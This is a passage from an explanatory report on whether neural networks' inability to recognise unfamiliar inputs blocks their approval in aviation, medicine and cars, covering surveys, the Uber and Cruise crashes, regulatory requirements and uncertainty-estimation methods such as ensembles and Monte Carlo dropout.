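Safety engineers came closer to naming the problem, although they were rating challenges that researchers had taken from earlier papers. *Safely Entering the Deep* (Borg, Englund et al., 2018) reports on six workshops with the Swedish car industry and a 2017 survey of 49 practitioners, of whom 20 worked mainly on cars and 14 in aerospace. The respondents rated robustness highest of the seven challenges, and 29 called it extremely important.

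Borg and colleagues defined robustness as operation despite invalid inputs or stressful conditions. This definition covers out-of-distribution inputs, but also conditions such as rain on a camera. Making a classifier robust means improving its accuracy on difficult inputs, whereas knowledge awareness requires it to detect when its answer may be wrong.

The respondents also rated five kinds of solution. Simulated test cases came first, with 18 people calling them extremely promising. Probabilistic methods, which included uncertainty calculation, came last, with a median rating of "somewhat promising". None of the respondents considered themselves an expert in machine learning, and eight had no knowledge of it, so the low rating may partly reflect unfamiliarity with the methods. Sixteen people commented on the findings, and one from the car industry mentioned uncertainty, but meant uncertainty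 in the sensor data.

Workshop participants gave particular attention to a "safety cage", a separate component that would monitor the network as it runs and provide knowledge awareness from outside the classifier. It would compare each camera image with the region covered by the training data and, if the image looked too unfamiliar, hand control to conventional software that uses no machine learning.

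Researchers who write about certification emphasize uncertainty more. *How to Certify Machine Learning Based Safety-critical Systems?* (Tambon, Laberge and colleagues, 2021) reviews 217 papers and treats uncertainty as one of the subject's six main pillars, alongside robustness, explainability and verification. The claim that experts distrust networks for lack of knowledge awareness may come more from this literature than from practitioners.

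### Aviation staff

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) asked aviation professionals about eight hypothetical uses of AI, one of which included a reject option. In that scenario, a drone scans an aircraft's hull, and the software shows green for a sound structure, red for an unsound one and amber for a section that a person must inspect. Respondents took the role of the maintenance expert who must then sign off the aircraft as airworthy.

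Berlenga (2025), in *Ethics for AI in Aviation*, reports survey results from 231 valid respondents. Of the 199 who rated their acceptance of the maintenance system, 49% were in favour and 35% against. EASA asked the opponents what would change their minds and what other ethical concerns they had, and sorted their replies into 283 items. The largest group, with 105 items, concerned effects on people, especially the unclear division of responsibility between the expert and the software. Another 94 items concerned the system itself, where the most common request was for human oversight (35 items). Explainability accounted for 39 items. Some replies asked for knowledge of the system's limitations, but fewer than the ten Berlenga required for a separate entry.

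The amber light evidently did not reassure these people. One of them was willing to certify that the automated check had taken place, but not that its result was right. The scenario didn't state how often a green light was wrong, so the opponents may well have doubted that the amber light would come on when it should. The scenario also ended with the respondent's signature, and the survey was about ethics, both of which will have steered people towards accountability.

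Of the 231 respondents, 171 rejected at least one of the eight scenarios. They gave 2,395 reasons, of which 30% concerned the AI system, 28% its effects on people, 11% the use of their data and 6% aviation safety. EASA's summary lists the limits of AI performance first among the top concerns. That concern might include behaviour on unfamiliar inputs, but it could equally mean ordinary inaccuracy.

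The clearest complaint about knowledge awareness comes from the European Cockpit Association, which represents pilots. In Halldale's *Navigating the Runway*, an article on proposed European rules, the association warns that an AI system at the edge of its operational design domain, the stated range of conditions in which it should work, may invent an answer without telling the user. The association also objects that the system may stop answering altogether, so it does not regard abstention as a solution in itself. Its main demands are that humans keep sole authority over decisions and that nobody use "black box" systems, whose workings people cannot understand or trace, for safety-critical tasks. This is an organisation's position and does not show how many pilots share it.

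### The Uber crash in Tempe

Accident reports can show whether an uncertainty signal would have prevented harm, although the causes of an injury need not be the causes of distrust. On the evening of 18 March 2018, a Volvo controlled by Uber's experimental driving software killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) reconstructed the software's behaviour in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

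The sensors detected her 5.6 seconds before the impact, when the car was travelling at 44 miles per hour. The software never classified her as a pedestrian:

| Seconds before impact | Class | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | Other | Stationary |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the neighbouring lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Switches between vehicle and other | Switches between stationary and along the neighbouring lane |
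| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the neighbouring lane |
| 1.5 | Other | Stationary, partly in the car's lane |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's path |

The software predicted an object's path from its earlier positions and the usual goal of its class, such as following the lane. Whenever the software changed an object's class, it discarded the earlier positions. The woman was walking steadily towards the car's lane, but after each change the software treated her as a new object with no history of movement.

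The class "other" meant an unknown object, the "none of these" answer that an ordinary softmax classifier lacks. But Uber's engineers had given unknown objects no goal, so the software treated them as stationary and ignored them unless they were directly in the car's path. Classifying an object as unknown therefore made the car less cautious.

When the software finally detected an emergency, 1.2 seconds before impact, it did not brake for one second. Uber had added this delay because it feared false alarms would cause violent, needless manoeuvres. The delay gave the software time to check the hazard and the human operator time to take over, but the software did not alert the operator when the delay began. By the time it ended, braking within the permitted limit could no longer prevent the collision. For that situation, Uber had programmed only an audible alert and a gradual slowdown.

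An uncertainty signal could have helped if Uber had connected it to the brakes, and the repeated changes of class were already a crude one. When the class changed to "bicycle", 2.6 seconds before impact, the car was about 48 metres from the point of collision. At 20 metres per second, and within Uber's limits on how hard and how suddenly the software could brake, it needed about 42 metres to stop. But a car that brakes whenever a class changes would probably brake constantly in ordinary traffic, and Uber was trying to avoid needless braking. Slowing down gently at the first sign of doubt would have been less disruptive.

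Part of the failure was in recognition, and an uncertainty estimate would not have fixed it. The design did not account for people crossing outside a crosswalk, although Uber's operators routinely encountered them. After the crash, Uber changed the software to account for such crossings and to keep an object's earlier positions when its class changed, and it removed the one-second delay. In Uber's simulation, a later version of the software classified the woman correctly 4.5 seconds before impact and braked in time. None of the technical changes the NTSB describes added an uncertainty estimate.

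The NTSB found that the probable cause was the operator's failure to watch the road because she was distracted by her phone. It also blamed Uber's poor safety culture, including weak risk assessment and operator supervision. Uber had switched off the Volvo's factory-fitted emergency braking. In Volvo's simulations, that system avoided the collision in 17 of 20 variations and cut the impact speed to below 10 miles per hour in the other three. The simulations assumed perfect sensors, but an ordinary backup that did not use the main software's confidence would probably still have saved the woman's life.

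The Tempe crash therefore supports the argument about knowledge awareness only in a limited way. The software had several seconds of conflicting evidence about an object it was tracking, but no safe way to act on the conflict. In the 2016 Tesla crash, by contrast, nobody had designed the system to recognise a crossing truck.

### A radiology system that lost its users' trust

In a medical example, trust in an AI system fell without any single accident. *Implementing an Artificial Intelligence Decision Support System in Radiology* (2026) reports interviews with radiologists before and during the system's introduction. Beforehand, the radiologists were guarded but willing, and one trainee thought it almost negligent not to look at the output. Once the system was in use, trainees complained of false alarms, too much output and missed findings, and one called it "too junior". The researchers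 concluded that trust fell because the system did not perform as promised, not because the doctors resisted innovation.

An uncertainty signal might have reduced the false alarms, but only if it distinguished them from correct findings. Suppose that 50 of 1,000 scans show a disease, and that the software marks 40 of these and 100 healthy ones. The hospital then hides the half of the marks with the lowest confidence. If marks with higher confidence are more likely to be correct, the remaining 70 might include 36 of the diseased scans. If confidence is unrelated to correctness, they will include only about 20, and the number of missed diseased scans will rise from 10 to about 30. Displaying a confidence score beside every mark instead would avoid these extra misses, but it would give more output to doctors who already complained of too much output.

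Such a filter would also have missed the false alarms of the chest X-ray network described earlier, which confidently reported collapsed lungs in patients who had none.

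## What regulators require and what holds up approval

Aviation regulators ask for uncertainty estimates, but the main obstacle to approving neural networks has been a lack of evidence about how their behaviour was developed. Authorities judge safety-critical software largely by how engineers developed it, and much of the usual evidence cannot exist for a network that learned its behaviour from data. The networks that have passed an approval process did narrow jobs, and their makers used tests to show how well they performed.

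### What Europe's aviation regulator asks for

The most explicit requirements are in EASA's *Guidance for Level 1 & 2 machine learning applications*, a concept paper published in March 2024. Level 1 software assists a person, while Level 2 software works in a team with a person and makes some decisions under that person's oversight. EASA describes the paper as a first set of objectives, not definitive guidance. But according to its AI roadmap, the agency already applies its concept papers to certification projects through special conditions, which are requirements for a particular product.

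Suppose a manufacturer seeks approval for a network that finds the runway in camera images during landing. Three of the objectives concern knowledge awareness directly:

- Under EXP-04, the system should be able to indicate its confidence in the network's output. The manufacturer may base this on measurements or on an estimate of uncertainty.
- Under EXP-05, the system should monitor whether its inputs stay within the operational design domain, in both range and distribution. If the domain requires visibility of at least 5 kilometres, a landing in 3 kilometres is out of range. If nearly all the training landings took place in summer, a month of landings on snow could respect every limit and still have a different distribution.
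- Under EXP-07, the system should monitor whether its confidence stays within the level specified for operation.

Under other objectives, the system should record the monitoring results, the crew's training should include procedures for handling them, and the crew should learn of unsafe operating conditions early enough to act. The Uber car in Tempe did not warn its operator in time.

The range check is the easiest of these to build, but it catches the least. A camera does not measure visibility, so the monitor must get it from another instrument or estimate it from the image. An unfamiliar vehicle on the runway does not push visibility, distance or light outside their limits, just as an X-ray of an unknown disease has normal pixel values. The distribution check could catch more, but a single image has no distribution, so the software needs either a collection of recent inputs or a measure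 of how densely the training data surround the new one. EXP-07 works only if confidence falls on unfamiliar inputs, and softmax confidence often stays high on them.

EASA does not prescribe a method for estimating confidence or a threshold. Werner, Christensen and colleagues (2026), in *Formulating a Learning Assurance-Based Framework for AI-Based Systems in Aviation*, note that the framework as a whole gives developers objectives but no regulatory guidelines on the tools and methods for meeting them. A manufacturer therefore has to choose a method and persuade the agency that it works. EASA has, however, been thinking about the subject for some time. *CoDANN II*, its joint report with Daedalean, a company that develops neural networks for aircraft, already had sections on out-of-distribution inputs and uncertainty estimation in its chapter on safety assessment.

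EASA classifies all of these objectives under explainability and treats the monitoring results as part of what the user needs to understand. This makes the survey results slightly harder to interpret, because aviation professionals who ask for explainability might partly want a working confidence signal, although respondents were not asked about this. But EASA does not expect such a signal to always increase trust. It notes that an explanation warning the user of a malfunction will not improve the user's trust in the system, even though the warning makes the user safer.

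### From guidance to rules

On 10 November 2025 EASA published NPA 2025-07, a notice of proposed amendment (a draft rule issued for comment). EASA describes it on its website as detailed specifications for trustworthy AI, written in response to the EU AI Act. The rules build on the 2024 concept paper, according to EASA's terms of reference for this work, *Artificial intelligence trustworthiness*. EASA told Halldale that the proposals address uncertainty in outcomes and behaviour on data from outside the intended operational domain, so the subjects of EXP-04, EXP-05 and EXP-07 carry over into the draft. The proposals also initially limit how critical AI's tasks may be and forbid certified systems from learning in operation.

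The draft does not yet connect to the rules that manufacturers and airlines follow. Bailey (2025), in *EASA opens first artificial intelligence consultation*, reported that a second notice in 2026 would fit the general framework into the regulations for each part of aviation. By September 2026 the agency was still working toward this, according to Ryan (2026) in *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit*. EASA (2026) did not include a second notice in the list of recent publications it gave in a paper for a conference of Asian and Pacific aviation authorities that month.

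In June 2026, EASA proposed a third issue of its concept paper, with comments closing on 12 August. It extends the guidance to Level 3, "advanced automation", where the human user may be remote or absent (EASA, 2026). When nobody is present to read a confidence indicator, the system itself has to respond to low confidence.

The industry's own standard is also late. Since 2019, a joint committee of two standards bodies, EUROCAE in Europe and SAE International in the United States, has been working on a document numbered both ED-324 and ARP6983, which sets out how to develop an aviation system that contains a trained model and how to establish confidence in it. An older EUROCAE committee page gave a target of 31 December 2025. In August 2025, SAE International and EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025) gave a target of June 2026 and reported that the committee was working through about 1,800 comments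 from a first ballot. EUROCAE's later page, *WG-114*, still lists the document as a draft, with a target of 31 December 2026.

The first issue will leave out the most critical software. Aviation engineers assign each piece of software a level according to the harm its failure could do, from A (could destroy the aircraft) to E (no effect on safety), and the draft covers only levels C and below. Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer report in *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification* that EASA will likewise initially refuse networks at levels A and B. They attribute this to limited operating experience and a lack of accepted assurance techniques. For now, even an excellent uncertainty estimate would not get a network approved at those levels.

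The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the US regulator, has written fewer general rules and settles the evidence case by case, but it has described to industry six characteristics for which it expects applicants to define requirements and supply evidence. According to Bezzecchi and colleagues, these are the model's precision, behaviour inside and outside its operational design domain, expected error, level of confidence, sensitivity to small changes in the input, and completeness of data. The FAA's main complaint about the draft standard is that it dwells on the development process and includes too little on evaluating the finished model.

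### Medicine

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has authorised far more AI products than any aviation authority. Its public list of AI-enabled medical devices has more than a thousand entries, most of them in radiology.

In 2025 the agency published draft guidance for such devices. A guide to the draft by Blue Goat Cyber, a firm that advises device makers, lists several additions to earlier expectations. Manufacturers would give users more information, including tables of performance for different groups of patients. They would also plan how to monitor performance after the device goes on sale and treat bias between groups as a safety matter. These additions all concern how a device performs across many patients. A table might show a doctor that the software does worse on older patients, which is part of what the clinicians in Toronto wanted, but it cannot identify the individual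 scan that the software is unable to judge.

In April 2018 the FDA authorised IDx-DR, the first device it allowed to give a screening result without a doctor interpreting the image. IDx-DR examines photographs of the retina for diabetic retinopathy, the damage that diabetes does to blood vessels in the eye. If the photographs are too poor, it returns "insufficient quality" instead of a screening result, and the operator takes new ones or refers the patient to a specialist.

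In 2018, Abràmoff, Lavin and colleagues described the trial behind the decision. They enrolled 900 people with diabetes at primary care clinics and fixed the pass marks in advance. The system had to correctly identify more than 85% of patients with the disease and more than 82.5% of those without it. It achieved 87.2% and 90.7%, but could not give a result for about 4% of participants. In selective classification terms, regulators accepted a coverage of about 96%, together with a measured error rate on the participants the system did classify.

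But IDx-DR's reject option checks image quality, and blur is mainly a source of aleatoric uncertainty. A sharp photograph of an eye disease that the system never learned could pass the check. The FDA dealt with part of this risk through the instructions for use, which told doctors not to screen patients who had symptoms such as persistent vision loss or blurred vision, or who had already had laser treatment, surgery or injections in the eye. The doctor, not the software, recognises that these cases are outside what the device can assess. This is easy and fairly reliable when the reason for exclusion is in the patient's history, but it doesn't help when the unfamiliar feature appears only in the image.

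### Cars

For cars, the international standard ISO 26262 covers faults, such as a failed chip or a programming error. ISO 21448 covers "functional insufficiencies", where the specification or performance is not good enough even though nothing has broken. An example is a sensor that fails to detect objects in heavy rain or fog (Jama Software, 2025). The Tempe crash fits this category well, because the software ran as written but its design did not account for people crossing outside a crosswalk.

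ISO/PAS 8800 applies both ideas to AI, defining AI safety as the absence of unreasonable risk from AI errors, whether these come from faults or from functional insufficiencies. A confident answer about an unfamiliar object would count as a functional insufficiency, so the standard covers missing knowledge awareness. According to UL Solutions (2025), a testing and certification company, experts from 17 countries contributed to the document, which dates to December 2024. A month later BSI, the British standards body, published a worked example, *Use case application of PD ISO/PAS 8800 for ML components* (2025). These documents explain how to build a safety argument, but following them is not enough to gain permission to put a driverless car on the road.

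In California, a company needs permission from the Department of Motor Vehicles to deploy driverless cars, and also from the Public Utilities Commission to carry passengers in them. Under the state's 2018 rules for driverless deployment, a manufacturer had to declare the car's operational design domain and certify that the car could not drive itself in places outside it. This is a kind of knowledge awareness for the whole vehicle, and a map and a position signal can provide much of it. Waymo, which operates driverless taxis, holds permits from both agencies.

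Limiting driverless cars to permitted roads does not help when something unusual happens on one of those roads. On 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless taxi belonging to Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The taxi also hit her and stopped. It then tried to pull over with her underneath and dragged her about 20 feet. She survived with serious injuries. On 24 October, the Department of Motor Vehicles suspended Cruise's driverless permits, saying that the cars were not safe for public operation and that Cruise had misrepresented safety information. Cruise paused its driverless service nationwide a few days later.

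Cruise's software detected a collision but misclassified it as a side impact, so it pulled the car over, as programmed. Software that could detect when a situation was beyond its competence could have kept the car where it was and called for help. A lack of knowledge awareness may therefore have contributed to the behaviour that led to Cruise losing its permits. But the department did not list missing uncertainty estimates among its reasons, and it objected to the company's conduct as well as to the cars.

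### The EU AI Act

The EU AI Act, in force since August 2024, applies across sectors. Article 15 requires makers of high-risk systems to achieve an appropriate level of accuracy and robustness and to state the accuracy in the instructions for use. Systems must be as resilient as possible to errors and inconsistencies, for example through backup and fail-safe plans. The article does not require a confidence score for each answer. In aviation, these duties apply indirectly, through rules EASA is drafting.

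Under the Act as adopted, the rules for high-risk uses such as recruitment and credit scoring start in August 2026, and those for AI inside regulated products such as medical devices start in August 2027. The European Commission's *Digital Omnibus on AI*, proposed on 19 November 2025, would delay these dates to December 2027 and August 2028 at the latest. The dates in the 2024 text are therefore no longer reliable for planning.

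| Sector | Requirement | Status | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aviation, EU | Indicate confidence; monitor inputs and confidence | Guidance since 2024, draft rules since November 2025 | EASA |
| Aviation, US | Evidence on six characteristics, including confidence | Settled case by case | Bezzecchi and colleagues |
| Aviation, industry standard | Development process for trained models, up to level C | Draft, target 31 December 2026 | EUROCAE |
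| Medicine, US | Information for users, monitoring after sale, control of bias | Draft guidance of 2025 | Blue Goat Cyber |
| Cars, international | Control of AI errors from faults and insufficiencies | Specification available since December 2024 | UL Solutions |
| Cars, California | Permits tied to a declared operational design domain | Rules adopted in 2018 | Department of Motor Vehicles |
| High-risk AI, EU | Appropriate accuracy and robustness | Act in force; later dates proposed for these duties | European Commission |

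### Evidence that a trained network cannot supply

Regulators normally approve aviation software based on its documentation. Engineers write down a requirement, for example that the system must warn the crew if the aircraft descends below 500 feet with its wheels up. Programmers write code for it, and reviewers trace every line back to the requirement it serves. They are suspicious of any line that serves no requirement, because it might do something nobody intended.

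The rule about the wheels cannot be traced to any single weight in a neural network, because the network's behaviour comes from many weights acting together. Bezzecchi and colleagues describe a similar problem in testing. For ordinary code, engineers measure how much of the program their tests have run. If the wheels were down in every test, the warning code would never run, and the coverage measurement would reveal the gap. In a network, every input exercises all the neurons to some degree, so a single test can reach 100% coverage while revealing almost nothing about what remains untested.

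Tracing matters so much because testing alone cannot show that critical software is safe enough. For large airliners, the usual limit for failures that could destroy the aircraft is about one in a billion flight hours, and a billion hours is roughly 114,000 years of continuous flight. Nobody tests ordinary software for that long either, but authorities accept it because they trust the disciplined process that produced it. With a neural network, much of that process is missing, and the remaining tests are not enough to show safety. A reject option does not solve this problem, since the manufacturer must still show that confident errors are rare enough, and a very low limit requires a very large number of test cases.

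EASA's substitute is learning assurance, a set of planned steps for finding and correcting errors in the data and the training. It depends heavily on showing that the data match the operational design domain. *Coverage-Driven Verification for Safety-by-Design in AI-Based Collision Avoidance Systems* (2026) separates two requirements for the data. They must be complete, with all the relevant combinations of conditions included, and representative, with the conditions in the right proportions. The summer landings in the earlier example could fail to meet either requirement.

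Completeness becomes very hard to show as the number of conditions grows. One approach that EASA suggests, according to *From High-Dimensional Spaces to Verifiable ODD Coverage for Safety-Critical AI-based Systems* (2026), is to divide the space of conditions into boxes and check the data in each. If engineers split each of $d$ parameters into $k$ intervals, the number of boxes is

$$N = k^d$$

Four parameters divided into ten intervals each give 10,000 combinations, which a large test programme might cover, but twelve parameters give a trillion. Many of those combinations will describe impossible conditions, but somebody has to show which ones. For a camera image, even the full list of parameters is unclear. As of August 2026, *Coverage-Driven Verification for Safety-by-Design in AI-Based Collision Avoidance Systems* still found no comprehensive process in the literature that met EASA's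 demands for both properties together.

This obstacle overlaps with missing knowledge awareness more than the others do, because an empty box is a region where the network's outputs are guesswork and epistemic uncertainty should be high. A manufacturer who could prove that no such regions exist would have little need for a monitor inside the domain. Without that proof, the manufacturer would want a monitor to catch whatever the data missed. EASA asks for both the monitor and the work on the data, so a good monitor does not replace that work.

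### What the successful applicants showed

Collins Aerospace, a maker of aircraft equipment, took a neural network through the FAA's process. The network recommends a cruising altitude to the pilot. Collins deliberately chose a low-risk function, at level D, where the pilot always decides. Bezzecchi and colleagues, one of whom works for Collins, list what the company submitted: the network's design, intended use and operational design domain; its training data and procedure; and test results for accuracy, reliability and compliance with the function's requirements. The FAA then approved a means of compliance, an agreed way to show that the network meets the existing rules. The list doesn't include uncertainty estimates for individual recommendations, though the reliability results may have provided some similar information.

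The choice of function also made uncertainty less of a problem. The network replaces a slower conventional algorithm, so engineers can presumably run the old algorithm on any input and compare the answers. Werner and colleagues describe a similar case, in which networks compress the enormous precalculated tables of ACAS X, a system that tells pilots how to avoid a collision. The compression loses some information, so researchers have proposed adding a "safety net" that guarantees the right output. Both systems had a source of correct answers before the network was built. Nobody has one for chest X-rays or street scenes, so evidence from these two systems does not carry over to classifiers used in an open world.

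The makers of IDx-DR, a screening test for diabetic eye disease, had to show that its accuracy on patients in ordinary clinics exceeded thresholds set in advance. A trial was enough because the tolerable error rate was high by aviation standards. A screening test that misses one case in eight may still be worth having if many patients would otherwise not be examined. At that error rate, a few hundred patients are enough to measure performance, and no one needs to trace the network's weights to requirements.

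The evidence therefore only partly supports Hasan and colleagues' claim that experts withhold approval because networks lack knowledge awareness. European and American aviation regulators both ask about confidence, and an applicant who ignored the question would have a weaker case. But in none of the decisions above did an authority give missing uncertainty estimates as its reason for refusing approval, which would be the most direct evidence for the claim. Networks are excluded from levels A and B because there is no accepted way to assure them. EASA's conference paper also suggests questions that an authority might put to an applicant in six areas, including the limits of intended use, evidence from edge cases, the choice of data, the role of the human, and the detection of drift after deployment. None of them is about whether the system can detect when an individual answer is unreliable.

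Bishop's 1994 account fits the regulators' behaviour better. It places the difficulty in demonstrating that a network's outputs will stay reliable. It also implies that adding an uncertainty estimate creates more work, because the estimate usually comes from a trained network too. The applicant then has to show that the estimate is reliable, with the same shortage of traceable code and complete data.

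## Estimating uncertainty by comparing several models

Two networks that fit their training pictures of cats and dogs equally well can still disagree about a bird. When they do, an engineer who runs both can see that the training data did not determine the answer, even though either network alone may have given a confident one.

Several methods estimate epistemic uncertainty by producing a number of models that fit the training data about equally well, then measuring how much the models disagree about a new input. If the models were trained to tell cats from dogs, they should mostly agree on new pictures of cats and dogs, because the training examples constrain their predictions there. The examples don't constrain their predictions on a picture of a bird, so the models may disagree, but nothing guarantees that they will. This is the main weakness of the approach.

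### Averaging over every plausible network

A Bayesian neural network has a probability distribution over its weights in place of one fixed setting. The distribution before training is the prior, and the distribution after taking the training data into account is the posterior. To classify a new input, the network averages over the posterior:

$$p(y \mid x, D) = \int p(y \mid x, w)\, p(w \mid D)\, dw$$

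Here $x$ is the input, $y$ a class, $D$ the training data and $w$ one complete setting of the weights. The integral averages the predictions from all settings, with settings that are more probable given the data counting for more. Suppose only three settings were possible, with posterior probabilities 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and they gave an X-ray a 0.9, 0.8 and 0.1 chance, respectively, of showing pneumonia. The prediction would be 0.45 + 0.24 + 0.02 = 0.71, and the spread from 0.1 to 0.9 would show how uncertain this prediction is.

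A real network has infinitely many settings. Daxberger, Kristiadi and colleagues (2021), in *Laplace Redux*, write the posterior as

$$p(w \mid D) = \frac{1}{Z}\, e^{-\mathcal{L}(D;\, w)}$$

where $\mathcal{L}$ is the total training loss, including any penalty on large weights. The exponential is easy to compute for one setting, but $Z$ is its integral over all settings, and for a deep network no formula gives that integral. Brute force is hopeless too. If each of a million weights could take only ten values, there would be $10^{1{,}000{,}000}$ combinations, each needing a pass through the training data.

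Some methods approximate the posterior directly. Markov chain Monte Carlo draws samples of the network's weights, and their distribution approaches the true posterior if it runs long enough. Variational inference learns an approximate distribution during training, usually by storing a mean and a spread for every weight, which doubles the number of parameters. Gillis and Trappenberg describe the sampling methods as more faithful but computationally demanding, and report that approximations requiring less computation often differ substantially from the most careful sampling. Most engineers who want several models therefore use simpler methods.

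### From one network to several

Dropout is a common training technique that switches off random units in a network at each step to prevent overfitting. Engineers normally turn dropout off for predictions. Gal and Ghahramani (2015), in *Dropout as a Bayesian Approximation*, proposed leaving it on, a method known as Monte Carlo dropout. The engineer trains one network as usual, then runs it perhaps 30 times on the same X-ray with different units switched off each time, averages the outputs to get a prediction, and uses their spread as the uncertainty estimate.

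The method assumes that these randomly thinned networks approximate the posterior well. Gal and Ghahramani proved that training with dropout fits an approximation to the posterior of a related probabilistic model, a deep Gaussian process, but even the best approximation of this kind can be poor. Lakshminarayanan, Pritzel and Blundell (2016) point out in *Simple and Scalable Predictive Uncertainty Estimation using Deep Ensembles* that any sensible approximation to a posterior must depend on the training data. If an engineer picks the dropout rate without using the data, that choice partly determines how uncertain the network appears.

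Gal and Ghahramani trained networks on measurements of atmospheric carbon dioxide from Mauna Loa in Hawaii, then had them predict a value far beyond the data. With dropout off, the network confidently predicted a senseless value. Turning dropout on did not correct the prediction, but the spread of predictions was large enough for a user to see that the value was unreliable.

The Laplace approximation also needs only one trained network. One can picture the training loss as a landscape over all possible weights, with the trained network at the bottom of a valley. Where the valley is steep, a small change in the weights ruins the fit, so the data determine the weights closely. Where it is flat, many values fit about equally well. The method places a Gaussian distribution around the trained weights $w^*$, narrow in the steep directions and wide in the flat ones:

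$$p(w \mid D) \approx \mathcal{N}(w^*, H^{-1})$$

The Hessian matrix $H$ holds the curvature of the loss at $w^*$. For a single weight, a curvature of 100 gives a standard deviation of 0.1, and a curvature of 1 gives a standard deviation of 1. To make a prediction, the engineer draws several settings of the weights from the Gaussian and averages the network's outputs, or uses a formula that approximates the average in one pass.

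The full Hessian of a network with 10 million weights has $10^{14}$ entries, too many to store. In *Laplace Redux*, Daxberger and colleagues review several shortcuts, such as ignoring interactions between weights or applying the method only to the last layer, and their software uses the last layer by default. They argue that the method's reputation for being slow and difficult is undeserved. Newer software such as *laplax* (2025) is designed to apply it efficiently to a network that has already been trained.

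The Laplace approximation covers only one valley of the loss and assumes that its shape is roughly Gaussian. The last-layer version also keeps the earlier layers fixed. If those layers do not use the feature that distinguishes a new disease, just as the prostate networks did not use tissue structure, every sampled last layer receives the same incomplete information. Toure and Stephens (2026), in *Not Just How Much, But Where*, found a related problem when they randomly replaced some training labels, which should raise only the aleatoric estimate. In a network with Bayesian training throughout, the epistemic estimate changed by at most 0.05% for each 1% change in the aleatoric estimate. When they attached a Bayesian final part to a frozen pretrained network, the epistemic estimate changed by 0.7% to 2% for each 1%. They did not test the Laplace approximation, but its last-layer version also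 relies on frozen features.

A deep ensemble averages the output probabilities of several networks trained separately on the same task. Lakshminarayanan and colleagues recommend using five. Each network starts from different random weights and receives the full training set in a different random order. Training each network on its own random resample of the data, a standard technique for other kinds of model, made results worse, probably because each resample contains only about 63% of the distinct examples.

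Ensembles rely on random starting points leading to meaningfully different solutions. The members usually settle in different valleys of the loss landscape, which is why Gillis and Trappenberg rate ensembles' uncertainty estimates above those of methods that explore one valley. Training one network most of the way and then splitting it into several copies saves money, but Ravanbakhsh, Nitchi and Ngo (2026), in *Scaling Laws of Ensemble Uncertainty in Language Models*, found that the later the copies split, the less they disagree.

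The table compares costs, counting the training of one ordinary network as 1 and one ordinary prediction as 1.

| Method | Training cost | Cost per prediction | Substitute for the posterior |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monte Carlo dropout, 30 passes | 1 | 30 | One network with random units switched off |
| Laplace approximation, last layer | 1, plus a pass through the training data | About 1 with the one-pass formula | A Gaussian around one trained network |
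| Deep ensemble, 5 members | 5 | 5 | Five separately trained networks |

Monte Carlo dropout adds no computation to training, but prediction takes more computation as the number of passes grows, as *Risk-Aware Machine Learning Classifier for Skin Lesion Diagnosis* points out. Running 30 passes takes six times as much computation as running an ensemble of five networks. If a network uses dropout only in its last layers, the earlier layers need to run only once, which removes much of the difference.

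### Separating disagreement from noise

Once several models have classified an input, the engineer needs a number for their disagreement. The usual choice starts from entropy, which measures how spread out a set of probabilities is:

$$H(p) = -\sum_k p_k \log_2 p_k$$

With two classes, entropy runs from 0 bits for a certain answer to 1 bit for an even split. If $M$ members give the probabilities $p_1, \dots, p_M$ and their average is $\bar p$, then

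$$\underbrace{H(\bar p)}_{\text{total}} = \underbrace{\frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M} H(p_m)}_{\text{aleatoric}} + \underbrace{I}_{\text{epistemic}}$$

The mean entropy measures the average uncertainty in the members' individual predictions. The remainder $I$, called the mutual information, measures how much the uncertainty about the class would fall, on average, if we knew which member was correct. It is zero when all members give the same probabilities.

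| Member 1 | Member 2 | Average | Total entropy | Mean entropy | Mutual information |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0.5, 0.5) | (0.5, 0.5) | (0.5, 0.5) | 1 bit | 1 bit | 0 |
| (1, 0) | (0, 1) | (0.5, 0.5) | 1 bit | 0 | 1 bit |
| (0.9, 0.1) | (0.6, 0.4) | (0.75, 0.25) | 0.81 bits | 0.72 bits | 0.09 bits |

When both members output (0.5, 0.5), their predictions indicate an ambiguous input, as might happen with a blurred X-ray. If one outputs (1, 0) and the other (0, 1), they assign full probability to different classes, so at least one has learned something wrong. The average is (0.5, 0.5) in both cases, so an engineer has to keep the members' separate outputs to tell the cases apart. In the last row, the members' probabilities differ by 0.3, but the mutual information is only 0.09 bits. Realistic values are often this small, so engineers have to choose a threshold from data.

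The labels "aleatoric" and "epistemic" are correct only if the uncertainty in each model's prediction reflects real ambiguity in the input, and researchers dispute how often that holds.

### An early test on retinal images

In *Leveraging uncertainty information from deep neural networks for disease detection*, Leibig, Allken and colleagues (2017) ran one of the first large medical tests of Monte Carlo dropout. They trained networks on photographs from a public competition to detect diabetic retinopathy, the eye disease that IDx-DR screens for, and tested them on another 53,576 photographs. They ranked the test images by the spread of the network's outputs and imagined sending the most uncertain ones to a doctor.

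With 20% of the images referred, the network was right on at least 90% of the rest, compared with about 87% when the referred images were chosen at random. Leibig and colleagues also measured the chance that the network scores a random diseased image above a random healthy one. For any sign of disease, this rose from 0.889 with no referrals to 0.908 with 20% referred and 0.918 with 30%. Choosing referrals by the ordinary softmax output worked much less well. For mild disease, it did worse than random choice until about 30% of the images had been referred.

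The gain was modest, and a better network could exceed it. On Messidor, a separate collection of retinal images, one of the paper's networks reached 0.978 at detecting moderate disease after referring 30% of the images. The paper's comparison table lists another group's network that reached 0.990 on a closely related collection without referring any.

The experiment is also better evidence about difficult images than about unfamiliar ones. The most uncertain images came mainly from the disease grades on either side of the line between "healthy" and "diseased", where doctors' labels are also least clear-cut, so the uncertainty was probably largely aleatoric. Leibig and colleagues gave the networks everyday photographs that did not show eyes. The networks were often uncertain about these, but also about many of the competition's retinal images, so uncertainty did not separate the two groups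 well. A separate model of the features the network normally produces distinguished them better.

### Which class the doubt is about

Leibig and colleagues had only two classes. With more, a single uncertainty score hides whether the models disagree about something dangerous. Toure and Stephens split the mutual information into a contribution from each class:

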